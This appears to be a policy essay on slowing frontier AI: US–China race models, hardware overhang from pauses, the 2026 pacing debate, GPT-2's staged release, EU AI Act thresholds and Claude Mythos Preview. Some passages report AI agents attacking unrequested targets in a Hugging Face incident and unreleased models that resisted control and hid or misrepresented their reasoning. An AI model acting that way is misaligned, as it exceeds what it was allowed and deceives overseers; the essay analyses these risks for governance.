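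*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest alone could lead both countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country that pauses is completely safe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and a catastrophe brings a loss of C, which can exceed 1.

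Suppose, for simplicity, that the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a country that races against one that pauses is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that breaks the pause gets 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. It will keep to the pause if C is above about 2.3. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, that threshold falls to about 1.3.

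But if the other country is already racing, pausing alone doesn't make a country safer in this simplified case, because the danger comes from whoever wins. Both countries might prefer a joint pause and still race because neither trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust. They also describe worlds in which each country pauses whatever the other does, both race, or only the one behind races. When the gap is wide, the leader can be willing to pause while the country behind is tempted to catch up.

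Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but argue that concern about AI is growing. The 15% figure is their interpretation of surveys that asked about several different outcomes, not a direct measurement. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is an author of all three papers that argue against racing, so the papers are not independent opinions.

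Developers who fear a technology more are not always more cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) extends its model to cases where the danger from a technology continues after developers stop improving it. A developer then stops only if further progress would increase the danger. If the danger is already severe, the developer has little future to protect and may race for longer. Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that a joint pause removes the danger. A moratorium is therefore easier to justify before anyone has built the dangerous system than after.

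Some writers prefer deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could fail if a government wrongly believed that a data centre was training such a system and fired missiles at it.

### Washington and Beijing talk

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss these risks directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

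Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control" (both accounts appear in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

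An unwritten promise gives neither side much to check. Verification would help most with facts that make a rival less frightening, such as what safety tests its developers run or whether its military keeps people in charge. Exchanging exact figures on their capabilities could do harm if the two countries turned out to be nearly equal and a small lead seemed decisive.

The incident channel has a related weakness. Confidential reporting works in Ding's model because the rival never sees the report, but here the rival receives it. A warning about an unreleased model would reveal to the other government how far the sender's developers had got. Both countries can more safely use the channel for accidents with systems that are already public, since the other side could find out most of what such a report contains for itself.

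## Would slowing AI down store up a larger jump later?

A joint American and Chinese pause would ease the pressure to cut corners, but it might also make progress more abrupt once it ended. Opponents of a pause often worry about hardware overhang, the build-up of computing power that software does not yet exploit. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with an imaginary five-year worldwide ban on improving AI that then ends completely. Engineers keep making better chips during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train a model with far more computing power than anyone used before, and AI quickly catches up with the level it would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers then have little time to study each new level of ability, and everyone else has little time to adjust.

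The risk of a larger jump later counts against a pause only if four things are true. Chips must keep improving and selling during the pause. Computing power must be the main limit on AI, so that adding more soon produces a better model. Governments must lift the restrictions suddenly and completely. And the harm from a sudden jump must outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

### A two-year pause in numbers

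The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the organisation updated in November 2026. If the total stock of chips grows at the same rate, and the largest training run always uses the same share of it, a pause of t years allows the next run to be larger by a factor of

2.5^t.

For a two-year pause, that is a factor of 6.25. According to Our World in Data, the largest training run with a published estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The first run after the pause could therefore use about 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

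Emberson gives a higher growth rate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the run would be eleven times larger. But the average includes 2023, when additions to capacity grew about sixfold (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the lower rate is probably a better guide to the next two years.

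Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than chip sales, because developers have also used more chips at once and trained for longer. If that growth continued without a pause, the largest run in two years would be 25 times the size of today's. The first run after a pause would be a quarter of that size. The pause would therefore not push AI beyond the level it would otherwise have reached, but it would compress about 14 months of ordinary growth into one step.

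Better training methods would enlarge the step. If researchers kept working during the pause and cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the first run after the pause would be worth 56 of today's largest runs instead of six. A ban on large runs would probably slow this research too, because some methods can only be tested properly at full size.

### What if chip production slows as well?

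A government could limit chip production during the pause, or chip buyers could lose interest. The table assumes that sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, that no chips wear out and that the largest run uses a constant share of the chips.

| Chip sales during a two-year pause | Size of the first run afterwards, compared with today's largest | Ordinary growth compressed into one step |
|---|---|---|
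| Computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.3 | 14 months |
| Spending stays flat, but each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year | 3.8 | 10 months |
| Computing power sold per year stays flat | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Sales stop | 1 | None |

Freezing chip sales at today's level would remove less of the jump than one might expect, because the stock of chips would keep growing. Sales have grown so fast that all the chips in existence amount to only about 13 months of sales at the current rate. Two more years at that rate would bring the total to 37 months' worth, nearly three times as much.

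Even stopping sales would not entirely rule out a larger run. The five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so they could rent more from others. But they would also need many chips in one place. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that stopped building during the pause could not begin an enormous run as soon as the pause ended.

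Chip sales may slow even without a pause in AI development. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the growth in computing power. Leading developers have been increasing theirs about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they have most of the chips, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep up that pace, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

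### How the pause ends

The next table compares three ways to reach a training run 25 times the size of today's largest. The assumptions are that runs grow fivefold a year unless something prevents it and that chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Path | Months until a run 25 times as large | Months during which developers have models from runs larger than today's |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 24 | 24 |
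| Two-year pause that ends all at once | 34 | 10 |
| Two-year pause, then a limit on run size that rises fivefold a year | 48 | 24 |

A pause that ends all at once delays the larger run by ten months, but it also removes 14 of the 24 months in which people could have studied the intermediate models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) state in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an overhang is bad on balance only if faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. Much therefore depends on how useful two years with today's models would be.

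Lifting the restrictions gradually gives people both the pause and the full 24 months, but it is difficult to enforce. On the day the limit starts to rise, developers have enough chips for a run six times larger than the rules allow, and the limit doesn't catch up with the chips for more than two and a half years. A company that broke the rules at any point in that period would gain a large advantage.

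### Jumps in other technologies

If pauses often led to jumps, the history of other technologies should contain some examples. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of technical progress. It looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped steady growth, which then resumed much faster because engines, materials or other inputs had improved in the meantime. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised, but it found no clear example of a jump after a pause.

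The land speed record came closest to showing a larger jump after a slowdown. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but progress stalled again before they quite reached the old trend. Few people spent much money on the record, so in a more important field somebody might have tried a jet engine sooner.

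Other cases fitted less well. The capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up with its trend, but only because one generation of cable needed three design changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while production methods improved elsewhere, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it. AI Impacts could not find comparable price data, so this is only indirect evidence that alcohol did not suddenly become cheaper. People discussing *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on LessWrong considered the American navy between the world wars as a possible case, but the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

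AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the people who campaigned for it are still around when it is due to expire. For instance, graded rules replaced the pause on recombinant DNA research. Investors and students also move to other fields, and students take longer to return than investors do. And if AI companies stop buying chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them.

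A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may differ from most technologies. Progress in a technology is usually limited by research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. Progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record gives this objection some support, since the cars depended heavily on engines that other industries were paying to develop.

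AI is a much larger part of the market for its chips than racing cars were of the market for jet engines, which makes a jump less likely. But companies would still need chips to serve existing customers during a pause in training, so demand might fall only a little. The historical search is not enough to tell which consideration matters more, because few technologies have stopped for an outside reason and then had every restriction lifted. If there were only five such cases, each with a 30% chance of producing a jump, there would be a 17% chance that none of them did.

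A hardware overhang can also arise without a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems.

### Would racing prevent the jump?

Some people go further and conclude from the overhang argument that developers should advance as fast as possible. The most capable AI would then always need much of the world's computing power, so no single breakthrough could suddenly fill existing machines with thousands of copies.

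Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing for this reason suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make AI reliably care about what its designers want. Building more capable models sooner does not provide that knowledge.

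They also doubt that racing would keep progress gradual. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might design better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster copies could soon follow. They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is plenty of room for greater efficiency. Training can also leave an overhang, because the computers that trained a model can then run many copies of it.

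Their reply relies partly on the idea that intelligence has thresholds beyond which its effects grow very quickly. They point to the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence, which was fast by evolutionary standards. That comparison shows such a change is possible but is little help in locating a threshold for AI. If there is no threshold, gradual experience with stronger models could still be useful.

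The growth of the chip industry is a more concrete reason to doubt the case for racing. The launch of ChatGPT started an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Rapid AI progress therefore leads people to build more hardware as well as use up what exists. *If Anyone Builds It* accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of using the overhang argument in 2023 to excuse moving fast, and then hurrying to build far more computing hardware. His inconsistency would not make the argument wrong, but the hardware expansion weakens its assumption that hardware stocks grow regardless of what AI companies do.

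### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

For years the heads of the leading AI companies mostly resisted calls to slow down. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that they now had to. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

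He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*

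Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to understand those dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, time spent studying today's models is worth much more than the same time would have been three years ago, which makes the ten-month gain in the table above more attractive.

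In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still opposes a complete stop. He calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes a law requiring companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

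In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but calculates that it would gain little time.

| Measure | Median delay before AI can do all AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

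Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during those weeks, so it can presumably make up most of the time afterwards. This is a small-scale version of the overhang argument, in which methods rather than chips accumulate during the delay. All these figures come from a model of AI progress whose estimates have very wide ranges, and progress has been slower than in Lifland's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

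Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

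A pause that long would make the hardware problem much worse, because at 2.5-fold growth a year, five years would allow a training run almost a hundred times as large as today's. An agreement like the one Lifland wants would need to limit chips as well, or specify how the restrictions would end. Both governments would also need to trust the inspections, whereas Amodei's waiting period could start in one country or even one company.

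Slowing down might also suit the leading companies. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes their concern about safety is sincere, but points out that a slower pace would help with several business problems caused by the rapid improvement of models, such as the use gap, which the companies would have more time to narrow. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, adds that a coordinated slowdown could ease the companies' financial strain, though there is no public evidence that cost pressure prompted their appeals. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they might lead companies to prefer limits that are comfortable for them over limits that are strict enough.

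Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects mainly to letting the industry set the pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He wants public authorities to set the pace and hold companies liable for harm. Lifland would also rather have the government than the developer judge a model's risks, although he expects the judgements to be contested.

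### What each kind of limit stores up

Larsen and colleagues support slowing AI but acknowledge that almost every proposal for doing so creates some kind of overhang. The proposals differ in what accumulates.

| What the rule limits | What accumulates | How the jump could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The size of training runs | Chips and better methods | The rule ends, or a developer breaks it |
| The share of computing spent on improving models | Chips serving customers or doing other work | Companies move the chips back to research |
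| How well a newly trained model predicts text | Unused training methods | The rule ends, or someone leaks or steals the methods |
| The release or internal use of finished models | Stronger models inside companies | Release, theft or permission to use them |

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, favour limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into research to make models more capable. Companies would log how they used their chips, and auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by about a year. In their illustrative example, a company uses 64% of its computing for this research before the cap. If the cap ended, that company could more than quadruple its research computing without buying more chips.

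OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

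A developer could evade the limit by training a capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, making its perplexity infinite, but it could still do nearly everything else. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. The limit also leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which Larsen and colleagues think might be enough to turn existing models into excellent AI researchers. They still support the proposal, and would like it more if it also restricted the development of new training methods.

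### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

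The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But some of the gap is on the public record. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof showed people outside the company that a much stronger model existed, but not what else it could do.

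Holding a model back keeps it from criminals but also keeps legislators, forecasters and competitors from learning what AI can do. Anyone who judges the technology by public models will underestimate it, and the error will grow if companies wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it. When a company releases the model, or a thief copies its weights, outsiders face several months of progress at once without having had a chance to prepare, although the developer may have seen it coming for some time.

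A model can also endanger outsiders before its release. The attacks in the Hugging Face incident came from unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Rules that apply only when a company sells a model would not cover this danger or the model's use in building its successors, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to delay.

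Evaluators who work inside the companies could tell the authorities what the companies have built without giving the public access to it. Anthropic has begun to let some in. Karpf doubts that they will stay independent, because those who earn far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and those whom the company's backers pay well have a different reason to please the company. Banks have had government supervisors in their offices for years, but only because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, so the company could end it when the evaluators found something it wanted to keep secret.

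## How have AI rules coped with abilities nobody had measured?

The first well-known restriction on a language model was voluntary, like Anthropic's arrangement with its evaluators. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, most of which came years later with better models. European legislators made a different mistake by drafting an AI law around particular uses, which they had to rework when models without a single intended use appeared. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find a weakness that cryptographers had missed in two years of review.

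### GPT-2 and the misuse that came late

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could write a coherent page or more. But even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not publish the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the feared misuses, including misleading news stories, impersonation, and mass-produced abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI instead published a version about a twelfth as large. It called this decision an experiment and admitted that it might not be the right one. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the full model,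 so it hoped only to gain time for a discussion.

According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and damaging the field's tradition of openness. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm, even if this model was not especially risky.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, while outside partners tested the biggest versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The two middle versions scored 6.07 and 6.72 out of 10, and the full version scored 6.91. The small size of that last increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full version. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other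 developers had by then published larger models.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now says the company treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, replied that no part of the decision depended on expecting a jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step, and many security experts thanked it. Brundage was more worried about the standard of proof that the new account implied, under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

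Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time, judged his own work more harshly. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concluded that the team had foreseen the right misuses but misjudged when they would come and how much they would matter. The team had not listed the use that proved most disruptive, which was producing low-grade text to make money online. It had asked what a group as skilled as itself could do with the model, but misuse became common only when anyone could use such models through a simple chat window. It had also properly tested only one of its fears, in a study of fake news articles.

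Clark suspects that holding GPT-2 back led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Restraint could not have lasted long anyway, because the cost of training the model fell, by his rough estimate, from at most $100,000 in 2019 to $500 five years later.

Brundage's argument defends the decision itself well. Delaying a research model by nine months did little harm, and OpenAI could end the delay whenever it liked, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The stages were less useful as evidence. Each stage released a different model, so several months without trouble from a small version revealed little about the largest, and GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic later showed how much can change between sizes. The episode also set a precedent, which some of its critics valued. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the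 gradual release but asked in MIT Technology Review "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A false alarm also makes the next warning less credible, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### The EU AI Act and the number 10^25

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by intended use and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess borrowers. This approach assumed that a system's purpose would show what harm it could do. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had no single purpose. The same model could tutor a child, screen job applications or draft a phishing email, and OpenAI could not know in advance which of these it would be used for.

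Legislators therefore added duties for general-purpose models before agreeing on the text in December 2023. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), developers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

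The 10^25 FLOP threshold picked out the very largest models of 2023, but nobody had measured how dangerous a model becomes at that level of training compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. The training run for GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times that much compute.

A fixed compute threshold can become too strict and too lax at the same time. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to get the same result. A model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold would still have to meet the heaviest duties, even if those models had no unusual abilities.

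Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each model if thirty exceed the threshold.

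The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of July's Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (an article in Chinese on the start of enforcement), quotes his complaint and adds that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had met a basic requirement to name a contact point for supervision.

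The Act's first major amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the legal website Mondaq. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, according to the National Law Review. The drafters' original rules will therefore apply after the general-purpose duties, which they added late and which are already in force. Enforcement of those duties began only four months ago, so there is little evidence yet about whether they make models safer.

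### Claude Mythos Preview and HAWK

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and another for 16, even though an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times.

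Mythos Preview outperformed its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by much more on one test than on another. On reproducing known flaws, the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%. On building working attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Somebody who followed only the first test would have had little warning of the second result.

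According to a lawyer at Paul, Weiss, Anthropic informed the American government about the model. It gave eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access for defensive work, and let more than 40 others use the model to check important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic restricted access to give defenders a head start. It staged access by user group rather than by model size, as had been done with GPT-2, so each stage revealed something about the model that the next group would get.

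Some people again suspected a publicity stunt. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that Anthropic later added safeguards and sold the model to anyone who could pay, and that several of its leaders had also worked on the GPT-2 announcement. But Anthropic had said in April that it would first test safeguards on a less dangerous model and then release models like Mythos widely, so the later release is not evidence of bluffing. There was also supporting evidence from outside the company. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had noticed about a month earlier that AI-written reports of flaws were suddenly worth taking seriously.

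Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* raises the better objection that one private company was deciding whose systems to protect first. It accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. But if the company overlooked the software of a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision would be harmed.

In July the same model, Mythos Preview, worked with one researcher to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a candidate for an American digital signature standard. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, and HAWK was designed to resist future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the attack. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026).

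Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so even the machine that broke DES in 1998 could, in a few years, break a key cut from 128 bits to 64.

Anthropic published the result on July 28, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). No one had deployed HAWK, so publication put no users at risk. Disclosing a flaw in an operating system takes more care, because attackers can use a public description to exploit the flaw until everyone has installed the patch.

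Expert review of a cipher has the same limitation as a test of an AI model. When reviewers find no attack, there may still be one that they were unable to find. Anthropic published this attack 16 weeks after it announced the model. If the model had been public during that time, somebody else might have used it to find a weakness in a scheme already in use, and kept quiet about it.

### How each instrument fails

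A rule that depends on an estimate of ability can go wrong in either direction. The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | If people underestimate the ability | If people overestimate the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | A model below the line escapes, even if a good scaffold makes it dangerous | Developers of harmless models above the line carry the full duties |
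| Ability threshold | A model passes because testers failed to draw out what it can do | A company holds back a model that does well on tests but not in real use |
| Staged release | The ability comes to light after wide release, too late if the weights are public | Users wait for the benefits, and competitors may copy the model meanwhile |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Evaluators may share the staff's blind spots, but have longer to notice | Evaluators can correct the mistake, though the public must take their word |
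| Reports of dangerous abilities to government | The company has nothing to report | Officials chase false alarms or restrict a product without need |
| Rules on firms instead of models | A small or new firm with a strong model falls outside | Large firms carry duties they did not need, at a modest cost for their size |

Governments chose compute thresholds because they are practical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that large training runs need thousands of chips, which are easy to detect and count and which only a few companies make. Officials can also know the size of a run before there is a model to test. The same paper warns that a small, specialised model can also be dangerous, and no limit on training compute will catch it.

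*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold with a reporting rule for models above 10^26 FLOP that the United States introduced in 2023 and has since revoked. Neither imposed any duty on the computing used to run a finished model. In Ansari's example, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24, well below both thresholds, in a model that reasons for longer or tries many times. The hundredfold saving is illustrative, not measured, and most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave much smaller gains. But even a fivefold gain is enough for a model trained just under a threshold to perform like one trained well above it.

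Ansari also looks at ways to regulate the running of models, such as checking customers' identities and monitoring what they do. Fifteen of the twenty methods use technology that companies already sell. But they work only if the company that runs the model cooperates, and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can remove its built-in controls.

How much a wrong threshold matters depends on what the rules require for models above it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute only as an initial way to find models that could have dangerous abilities, before anyone knew whether they did. A false alarm takes some staff time if the developer must run tests and report the results, but it can stop a useful product if the developer needs a licence.

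Ability thresholds target dangerous abilities directly, but they depend on how well testers elicit those abilities. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on some test, and users typically add 15 points within a year by building better scaffolds. A regulator who sets the limit at 50 will approve a model that scores 40 and later becomes dangerous. A limit of 35 avoids this mistake but also blocks models that nobody ever improves. The right margin is a matter of judgement, and 15 points may be too few, since GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by about 30 points.

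In a staged release, a company may prefer early testers who will not embarrass it, and testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets access first. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from each release works best when companies release often and change little between models. Experience with an old model is a poor guide to a new one that is very different.

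Some failures appear only after weeks of ordinary work, so evaluators who stay inside a company are more likely to find them than testers who visit before a launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited group of staff used for long tasks. It went wrong in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored some access.

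Reporting an AI system's abilities takes little effort, but a company can report only the abilities it has found. A duty to report incidents also covers abilities nobody foresaw, because the incidents they cause are still visible, but those reports come after the harm. Regulators need both kinds of report, because ability reports may arrive in time to prevent harm and incident reports reveal what tests missed.

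Rules that apply to firms don't require regulators to judge which models are dangerous. They can require any company that spends heavily on AI research to have a safety team, secure its model weights and protect employees who raise concerns. These rules cover unreleased models and new scaffolds as well as products, but they can miss newcomers. Before January 2025, few American officials would have thought to list DeepSeek as a leading developer.

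### The American measures of 2026

The main federal arrangement in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, applies to firms. President Trump and leading AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

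By that schedule, the companies will hire their auditors a month before anyone has settled what they should check. The gap is short, and auditors can use it to get to know the companies. A more serious question is what auditors will do if they find that a company has underestimated a model's abilities. An audit of internal controls can show that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that those tests were good enough.

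Three proposals in Congress would go further. None had become law by December 4, 2026, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

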